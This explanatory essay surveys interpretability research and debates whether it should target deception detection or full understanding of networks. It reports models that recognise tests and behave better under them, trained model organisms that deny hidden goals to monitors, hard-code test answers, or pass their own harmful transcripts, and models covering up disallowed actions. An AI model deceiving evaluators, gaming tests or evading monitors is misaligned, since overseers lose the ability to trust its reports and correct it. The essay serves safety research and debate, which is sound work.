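# Choosing which safety questions interpretability research should target

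## What interpretability research does and which safety questions it could serve

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the resulting program line by line. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior (billions in a large model), until it does its task well. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The finished model may write working code or suggest a diagnosis, but its developers usually cannot say which of its computations produce these outputs.

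Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the mechanistic branch as trying to find the algorithms a network has learned, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Many people in the field do this work because they worry about AI safety and hope to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that the step from understanding a model to making it safer remains largely untested. Much therefore depends on which safety problems researchers choose to work on.

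### One false answer, from outside and from inside

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the small production model of the AI company Anthropic. When they asked it for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, the model apologized and said it could not name one with confidence.

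A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. An investigator using such methods could repeat the question a hundred times, swap in other names, ask how sure the model is and look up every title in a database. This takes little effort and might well establish a pattern, such as invented titles for famous names and refusals for obscure ones, but it would not identify the cause. The network may store a wrong fact about Karpathy, or it may store nothing about his papers and produce a plausible title anyway. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical inputs and outputs can run very different computations, and the difference may only become apparent when conditions change.

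Looking inside a network starts with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. At each layer, the activations for each token form a long vector *h*, whose entries are called neurons. Reading neurons one at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*. These directions interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one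 concept. In the simplest case, it is one of these directions.

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions without any list of concepts to look for. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where the *d*'s are learned directions, *m* is usually much larger than *n*, and training pushes all but a few of the weights *f* to zero. A researcher then reads the texts on which a given weight is large and gives that feature a label. The label is a human judgement, and the sum never matches *h* exactly. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of this tool, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features together imitate the work of the model's neurons across layers. Theirs had 30 million features.

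Some of those features turned out to be relevant to the Karpathy answer. They form a circuit, a small set of connected network parts that together produce a behaviour. The circuit seems to work as follows. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. This suppression lets the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Michael Batkin's name is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model responds to a question about him with an apology. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to weakly activate several "known answer" features, which suppress the default, so the model gives a plausible guess even though it has no correct title to give.

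At this stage the circuit is only a hypothesis, because the researchers found it in an imitation of the model. They test it on the original by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough on the Karpathy question, the model refused to answer. When they boosted similar features on the Batkin question, it named a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar directions with sparse autoencoders, and could steer a model into refusing questions about known entities or inventing facts about unknown ones. Two groups found the mechanism with different tools, which is decent evidence that it is real, but it is probably incomplete. The interventions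 had to be much stronger than natural activations. And if the simple account were right, boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should have produced a refusal, but it did not.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. They might collect activations from questions the model gets right and wrong, and fit a weight vector *w* and bias *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is high for one group and low for the other. Running the probe afterwards takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed *h*. But a probe detects correlation, and activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a small study, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. A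 probe for "this question has no answer" could be accurate on such a model and still do little to explain why it gave a false answer.

Probes also require someone to think of the property beforehand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches on this basis. Reverse engineering starts with the network's parts and tries to find out what each one does, while concept-based work starts with a concept and looks for where the network represents it.

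### The candidate questions

When a model invents a citation, the result is a nuisance. A more capable model could produce the same false sentence for a worse reason, such as to mislead the user, conceal a goal, or deliberately fail a test, and each of these calls for a different response. Most of the questions below are among the research directions that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has proposed, but the last is older and much more ambitious.

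| Safety question | What an answer would look like | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model deceiving us? | Under a stated definition of deception, a signal that separates deceptive answers from honest mistakes, with known error rates | One answer, or every answer if the signal runs as a monitor |
| Why did it take this harmful action? | A causal account of that action which tells scheming from confusion and survives attempts to refute it | One event |
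| What goal or knowledge is it hiding? | The goal or secret stated in words, so that others can check it against behaviour | One goal or secret, across many situations |
| Does it know it is being tested? | Evidence that the model recognises the test, and a measure of how it behaves when researchers suppress that recognition | One set of tests |
| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Evidence of ability above the score shown, for instance an intervention that raises the score without teaching the model anything | One capability |
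| Is it being misused? | A cheap flag on each conversation, with few enough misses and false alarms to act on | One property, in every conversation |
| What did a training method change? | A list of differences between the model before and after, showing whether the method removed a behaviour or only hid it | One comparison of two models |
| Is it aligned overall? | Grounds for believing that nothing in the network would cause serious harm on any input, including inputs nobody has tried | Everything the model might do |

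### Explaining one event and certifying a whole model

Determining whether Haiku would ever mislead a user requires far more of an explanation than determining why it credited Karpathy with that paper, because the explanation has to cover everything Haiku might do rather than a single event.

An explanation of one model behavior can be credible even if it leaves out most of the model. The circuit above ignores almost all of the 30 million features, but it deserves some belief because suppressing the few features it names changes the answer. Google DeepMind's team relies on this in their example of a model that inserts a security vulnerability into critical monitoring code. Its developers should raise the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly if the model was scheming, but an ordinary fix will do if it was confused. To decide between the two, investigators need enough evidence for one hypothesis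 about one act, which the team describes as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The team admits that this is the easier problem, and solving it does not show what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving everyone.

When a claim is about the whole model, the danger could be in whatever the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They say that finding no problems in a model with their method should only slightly lower anyone's suspicion of it.

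Incomplete interpretability tools can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism long before they can show that it doesn't. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and that a search finds it 25% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 7.7%. A search that detects 99% of such mechanisms would lower it to about 0.1%. But if the weaker search does find something, the model certainly contains the mechanism, because the search never raises false alarms.

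Generalising from one explained event to the next is also risky. In the same study, the team examined a model that other researchers had given the hidden goal of pleasing the known biases of a reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same 100 texts without that format. One of the biases favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the team suppressed the bias-related features, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. When the model showed another of the biases by recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came through routes that bypassed those features, although suppressing them still changed the answer to vegetables. An investigator who assumed that a correct explanation of the poem also applied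 to the soup would have been partly wrong. Neither result shows whether the model has a second hidden goal.

Monitoring for misuse is a moderately demanding use of interpretability. A monitor has to work on every conversation, but it looks for only one property and can make some mistakes if a slower, more resource-intensive check follows it. Developers need to measure its error rate, but they don't need to explain the underlying mechanism.

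Interpretability research still has reason to target certification. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, so Barez and colleagues list proof of absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. Current tools handle this question worst, however. Barez and colleagues also report that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace.

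### Why researchers have to choose

The field has grown quickly but still has only some hundreds of people, and tracing a mechanism takes a lot of their time as well as computing power. They also can't build general tools now and choose the question later, because different tools suit different questions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reviews a year spent largely on sparse autoencoders. The team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it now thinks researchers who already know what they want to detect do better to build a dataset for that purpose. Researchers looking for an unknown hidden goal should therefore probably work on a different method from those building a misuse monitor.

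A finding can also be true without changing any safety decision. The Karpathy circuit is good science, but anyone who needs a reliable bibliography will check the titles against a database regardless of how the circuit works. By contrast, when Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for misalignment, the tests showed a rate of 0%. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model recognising the tests. After researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This result changed how much anyone could trust the tests, even though the researchers understood very little of the model's workings.

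In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a two-step filter for choosing projects. The first step keeps the problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence to turn out well, and the second keeps those that interpretability researchers are better placed than others to solve. Few would dispute this filter, but there is disagreement about which problems pass it.

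Some researchers would put deception first, because a model that deceives its evaluators makes every other test of its safety unreliable. They want a way to detect deception that doesn't depend on what the model says. Others would aim for a complete causal account of how a model computes its outputs, even if that takes considerable resources, because they think partial explanations will miss dangers nobody anticipated.

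The Google DeepMind team prefers to work on concrete problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. The team accepts partial understanding if it improves the result on the task. Others would put less weight on interpretability, since black-box tests, monitoring of written reasoning and tight limits on what a model can do may improve safety more for the same effort. They think work on internals is worthwhile only if it succeeds where those simpler methods fail.

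## The case for detecting deception first

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release largely by testing how it behaves. Researchers who want interpretability to target deception first are worried that a deceptive model could pass all of these tests. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. Here the false belief would be that the model is safe, and the outcome might be its release.

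Their argument has five steps:

1. A capable model can often tell when someone is testing or watching it.
2. If it has goals that its developers would reject, it has a reason to behave well during the test, because otherwise they would retrain it or hold it back.
3. Its answers then match those of an honest model, so the answers can't show the developers which kind of model they have.
4. The two models reach the same answers for different reasons, so their internal computations should differ.
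5. Researchers who can read those computations could therefore catch a deception that no behavioural test would reveal.

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a model is deceptive by P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | honest). If both kinds of model pass 95% of the time, this ratio is 1, and a developer who put the chance of deception at 10% before the test should still put it at 10% afterwards, however many such tests the model passes. Suppose the developer also has a detector that reads the model's internals, misses 20% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If the detector does not flag the model, the chance of deception falls to about 2.3%, so even a mediocre detector helps when the other evidence carries no information.

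### What behavioural tests can miss

There is decent evidence that models recognise tests. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model's measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The result shows that recognising a test can change behaviour, but not that the model was trying to fool anyone. It might only have learned that certain kinds of prompts call for careful answers.

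Evidence about motive was weaker at first. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, only experiments with somewhat artificial training. More worrying evidence has since emerged. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. An attempted cover-up is fairly direct support for the second step, although hiding one action falls far short of misleading evaluators consistently over months.

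Developers can also have a second model read what the first one writes. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to show how this goes wrong. FAR.AI's Deception Team, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), describe three model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw:

- One used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. It convincingly denied this goal to a monitor that interrogated it, but admitted it to anyone who supplied a password. The password matters because it shows that the model could report the goal it was denying.
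- Another solved a programming problem by hard-coding the answer to the only test case, then gave a dubious argument for not writing a general solution. A weak monitor, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accepted this even after an explicit warning to look for hard-coding.
- The last served as a monitor itself. It judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always passed its own when they contained help with biological weapons.

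The team trained these flaws in on purpose, so the examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. A stronger monitor might well have caught the hard-coding, but the team argues that developers may not be able to get a monitor that is both strong enough to follow the model's work and trustworthy enough to report it honestly.

The best reason to rank deception above other targets is that it may be harder to work around in tests of alignment than in tests of ability. When a model hides an ability, developers can often recover it by fine-tuning the model on some correct answers, without detecting the deception. The FAR.AI team thinks it is unclear whether tests of alignment have an equivalent. Without one, developers would have to check every high-risk situation the model might meet after release and also rule out that it recognised the checks.

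### Whether internals would give a deceptive model away

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that researchers could recognise deception inside a model. Two models that would act differently after release must differ somewhere in their parameters, but a detector works only if that difference is active while the model takes the test. The difference must also look similar enough across situations that researchers who have studied it in known lies would recognise it in an unknown one.

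The FAR.AI team argues that the work of deceiving should leave a trace inside a model. A model that deceives only when it won't be caught, or that invents plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, has to keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is concealing it. The team admits that a model could also learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, in which case it might represent neither. The argument is therefore strongest for elaborate deception, which is somewhat reassuring because that is also the most dangerous kind. However, the argument is based on what models probably need, and doesn't establish that they contain these representations.

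The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats the same claim as an open problem. In *Interpretability*, part of its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", meaning mechanisms that a very powerful system would have to use to deceive anyone. If they exist, a detector for them would cover lies that researchers had never seen. Otherwise, each new kind of lie could require a new detector.

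The institute also asks whether researchers can distinguish an intent to deceive from falsehood, or from the model's representation of what a user believes. These would be easy to confuse. For example, a detector that responds whenever the user holds a false belief would flag an honest tutor correcting a student's mistake. Some researchers doubt that intent can be read from a model's internals at all. Those who think it can still need examples of deception with trustworthy labels to test a detector.

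### Who holds the view, and in what form

FAR.AI's team most strongly supports detecting deception first. They call deception a core challenge for alignment and find it very hard to imagine being highly confident in a model's alignment in the near term without effective lie detection. They favour white-box methods, which use a model's internals, but would keep black-box monitoring alongside them.

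UK AISI makes a more limited claim. It expects that many risks from future systems would shrink if developers could ensure that those systems were honest and forthcoming, and it puts lie detection first among its interpretability problems. But its agenda also includes decomposing future models, intervening on a model's beliefs, and finding the contexts in which a model would behave badly. One of its newer suggestions is to combine a lie detector with interrogation. The interrogator's question specifies exactly which claim to check, and the detector might still work if the model lies convincingly in its answer.

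The best-known statement of the argument is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which compares testing for deceit through behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer can be informative, but it is obviously unreliable. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to lie, but also tendencies to seek power, weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards, and the model's overall strengths and weaknesses. He also thinks that if advanced AI is dangerous, interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence, which could persuade people unmoved by theoretical arguments.

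In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, he personally would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or roughly between 2030 and 2035. He didn't give an error rate for "reliably" or list the problems that "most" refers to, so it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met its goal. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the full diagnostic tool could arrive years after the systems that most need it, which is why he called for more researchers and for export controls that might give them more time.

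Anthropic's published aims for 2026 were narrower. In February it set a goal for its alignment assessments, the checks it runs on a model's behaviour and tendencies. Part of the goal was for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). The company had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. It warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before the model's release.

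On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, but less extensively than it had intended. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include interpretability evidence. This is progress in adoption, but the company did not state in that update how often the evidence revealed something that behavioural tests had missed, which readers would need to know to judge the original goal.

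By December the interpretability team had moved further towards immediate uses. Lindsey writes that it had historically focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, and that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons strengthens the case for detecting deception, because a monitor that reads only text has less evidence as models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

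### What developers would do with a detector

Developers could run a deception detector during alignment tests before release. The FAR.AI team fears that a misaligned model will deceive its evaluators and cause harm once deployed, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. With a reliable detector, developers could catch the deception, change the training and try again, instead of having only one chance to get alignment right.

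A deception detector used before release can be slow and expensive, and it can miss many individual lies. Suppose a deceptive model lies in 50 test answers and the detector has a 30% chance of catching each lie. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 50 is 0.7⁵⁰, or less than one in 50 million. But if the detector cannot detect the kind of lie this model tells, it will miss all 50. Covering many kinds of deception therefore matters more than high accuracy on each answer, provided that false alarms are rare enough for a flag to be informative. The tests also have to give the model occasion to lie.

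During deployment a detector, like a misuse monitor, has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation, and it needs a slower check to review what it flags. At a service that handles ten million conversations a day, one false alarm per 1,000 conversations would send that check 10,000 flags a day. Misses are more serious than in pre-release testing because one missed action may be enough to cause the harm. A detector would need an extremely low miss rate to prevent disasters alone, and FAR.AI's team considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection.

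The most ambitious proposal is to use a detector in training, where it could help people supervise work they cannot check themselves. The FAR.AI team imagines asking a model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, supplying "yes" as its reply, and checking whether the detector flags that "yes" as a lie. Nobody yet knows whether detectors work on answers the model did not choose. Training a model against a detector may also teach it to evade detection rather than to be honest. The detector would have to stay accurate throughout training, which is much harder than being accurate on a fixed set of examples. The team is fairly hopeful because it expects ordinary training to put less pressure on a model's internals than on its outputs, but it says the research is not yet advanced enough.

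Amodei would keep interpretability out of the training of production models. He compares it to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training so they can check the model on it later. He would even limit how often developers adjust a training run in response to interpretability findings, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test. If he is right, developers have to choose between using a detector to train a model and keeping it as an independent check on whether that model is safe to release.

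### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda answered the argument in May 2025, in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He now thinks this reasoning is right about the flaws in judging a model by its behaviour, but applies a double standard by assuming that reading the model's internals has no equally deep flaws.

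His claim is about superintelligent systems and high reliability, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to reach this level through current research approaches. Some of his reasons concern the tools. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools make errors and miss things, researchers can misread the features they find, and most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Scaling up would probably mean handing much of the work to language models, which would add their own errors. Researchers also have no known correct answer to compare an explanation with, so they measure their progress by imperfect substitutes.

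Other reasons concern the models themselves. Nanda thinks they contain some clean structure alongside a long tail of messy heuristics and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he isn't sure. The long tail makes it very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the network would be enough, or 99.99%. A smart model might also learn to make its computations opaque to interpretability tools. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations, especially when the system is smart enough to evade people's plans in ways they can't foresee.

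He isn't very confident in this forecast. A new way of training models or of doing interpretability could change it, and so could large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem before superintelligence arrives. Without such a breakthrough, he sees only two options: not building superintelligence, or deploying it with safeguards that may fail.

Nanda would still fund interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. A layer can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the others, as long as it fails on different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. If their errors are independent, only 8% get past both. If every model that fools the tests also fools the probe, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. The probe's value therefore depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with those of the other checks, which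 its accuracy alone does not measure.

He also expects interpretability to improve behavioural tests, for instance by making a model believe that nobody is testing it. And when a model does something strange, such as putting a vulnerability into critical code, investigators could use interpretability to find possible explanations, then verify them by other means. These uses would justify the investment even if they only helped with powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence. For those systems, though, he probably preferred monitoring the chain of thought, which he thought offered easier gains, while accepting that written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing. The decline in monitorability that Lindsey describes weakens the case for that preference, but it doesn't make models' internals easier to read.

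Nanda originally framed his post as a refutation of the claim, which he attributed to Amodei, that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei had not explicitly written anything that strong, so he changed the framing and apologised, but stood by the content. The correction was fair, since Amodei had noted that interpretability was not the only tool for reducing risk, and in his January 2026 essay he presents it as one of several independent ways to make models safe.

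The two still disagree about how good interpretability will become. Amodei expects a reliable diagnostic tool within about a decade, while Nanda thinks high reliability would take a breakthrough. Since Amodei never gave a number for "reliable", some of this disagreement may be about what the word means. A tool that found nine in ten serious problems might fit Amodei's description but fall far short of Nanda's 99.9%.

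## The case for understanding whole networks first

A detector can be accurate without detecting what its builders think it does. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example from image recognition in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Image-recognition networks reliably contain a feature for dogs' heads. But a probe for dogs' heads also works slightly earlier in the network, before that feature appears, when the network has only found snouts, fur and eyes. Together, these predict a head very accurately. Researchers who search a network for a concept they already have in mind can easily find convincing evidence for a mistaken idea. A deception probe could go wrong in the same way if it responds to something that usually accompanies lies.

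Olah therefore favoured reverse engineering. Once researchers understood a network's smallest parts, they could check any larger claim about the model against them, much as a programmer can in principle reduce any program to machine instructions. His "north star" for safety was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance over some set of inputs, whereas this claim covers every possible input. Olah suggested that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers reason about everything it could do. They would first have to undo superposition and make their methods work on very large models. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it had a significant chance of failing.

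Two and a half years later, after Google DeepMind's team had turned to more pragmatic work, Leo Gao of OpenAI still defended the old goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) as a personal opinion.

### Gao's two reasons

First, understanding a network can distinguish between hypotheses that its behaviour cannot, such as hypotheses about whether the model is scheming. Gao compares this to finding a fault in software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few chosen values each time the program runs, but each run gives only a few bits of information, and the combined picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state directly, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making.

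The comparison to a debugger explains well why understanding a network would be valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. A debugger displays variables that a programmer named, alongside code that a programmer wrote. Researchers can already print every activation in a network they have access to, but the activations don't come with names. Programmers also use debuggers to fix one fault at a time, without understanding the whole program or proving that it has no other faults. The analogy therefore supports careful explanations of single events at least as well as it supports understanding the whole network.

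Gao's second reason is that artificial general intelligence will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to it. If developers don't know why an alignment method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He likens relying on such a method to fixing broken software by toggling settings until it runs. Developers who understood the method would have a better idea of which changes might break it, and might get some warning before it failed.

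Knowledge of one network helps with the next only if both compute in similar ways, a property Olah calls universality. He expected it to hold to some extent, but most of his evidence came from image models. If future systems are very different, particular circuits may not carry over, and the lasting benefit would have to come from general principles and better methods.

### Two ways to measure understanding

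Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. He proposes two kinds of test, both of which check whether a model still performs well after researchers replace part of it with their explanation of that part. Performance here usually means loss, where lower is better. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

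One test is for features:

1. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, for example "names of cities".
2. Someone who has not seen the real activations, usually another language model, uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is at each token of a text.
3. The researchers put these predictions into the network in place of the real values and let it finish its computation.
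4. They compare the new loss with the original. If the explanation captures everything important about the feature, the loss should hardly change.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder to imitate the layer with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, and had Llama 3 8B predict the features' activations from one-sentence explanations. Replacing all the activations with these predictions raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero, so by this measure the explanations were almost useless.

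The main problem was false positives. If the predictor had correctly identified 99% of the inactive features, it would still have switched on about 320 wrong ones at each token, ten times the number that should be active. It identified only about 80%, which implies more than 6,000 wrong ones. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct predictions. A stronger predictor would probably do better today. Even so, an explanation that sounds right to a person reading a few examples can be far too imprecise to substitute for the feature.

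Gao's other test is for circuits. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check that the model can still do the task, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. Then they disable only the circuit and check that the model fails, which shows that it is necessary. A common way to disable a part is mean ablation, which freezes its activation at its average over a set of texts.

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, is stricter. It has two conditions:

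- If researchers claim that two values of an activation mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect performance. Suppose they claim that a neuron is positive whenever a string opens with a double quote. They should be able to replace its value on one such string with its value on any other.
- If they claim that a part is irrelevant, they should be able to replace its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, instead of only the average.

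According to Gao, the strongest metrics the field can think of give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing interpretability technique. He is fairly cheerful about this, since it means the field has plenty of room to improve and won't run out of things to measure. But a test that every method fails can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do much harder work for a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

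Even when a score looks perfect, the explanation might be missing much of the network's structure. Lucius Bushnaq points out in his *Shortform*, a collection of informal posts, that the same drop in performance probably means far more missing structure in a strong model than in a weak one. If researchers destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the rest might still predict most common tokens roughly correctly. This is a serious problem for safety because the dangerous mechanism may be one that the model rarely uses. If removing it raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, which is too little for anyone to notice.

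### From two dozen heads to half a dozen channels

Gao's evidence of progress starts with a circuit that researchers found in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means finishing sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the market, Ben gave a basket to" with the name "Anna". It contains over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one token to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit includes more than 1,500 channels. It doesn't explain the layers between the heads.

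In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly every parameter is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to a great many others. Gao and colleagues instead trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest parameters to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places.

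The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that, with everything else mean-ablated, reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. Disabling the smaller circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

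One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that is active on any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

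A more revealing circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With *b* opening brackets in *n* tokens, the average is proportional to *b*/*n*, so two brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list twice. Both predictions held for the full model, with nothing removed. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability, a small example of the transfer that Gao hopes for.

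The comparison with 2022 makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The earlier researchers counted whole heads, including channels that may not matter, so part of the difference comes from the new method's finer unit. They also studied an ordinary model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges this second difference in a footnote but guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

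Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. When Gao announced the paper (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Even the bracket circuit would probably have been hard to trace without examples chosen for the task, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

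Gao and colleagues see two ways forward. They could build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in frontier models. Or they could train a sparse model to match an existing dense one on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, and connect the two with small translators called bridges. In an early test, they changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line, had a weaker effect.

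Later work supports parts of this programme. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of existing models and found that the neurons form about as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. If that holds up, researchers may not always need to train a special model.

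### Small circuits that may be wrong

A small circuit that performs well can still misdescribe the model. Jacob Drori, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. He mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable. He then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10, but the search should not have found a circuit for the nonsense task at all.

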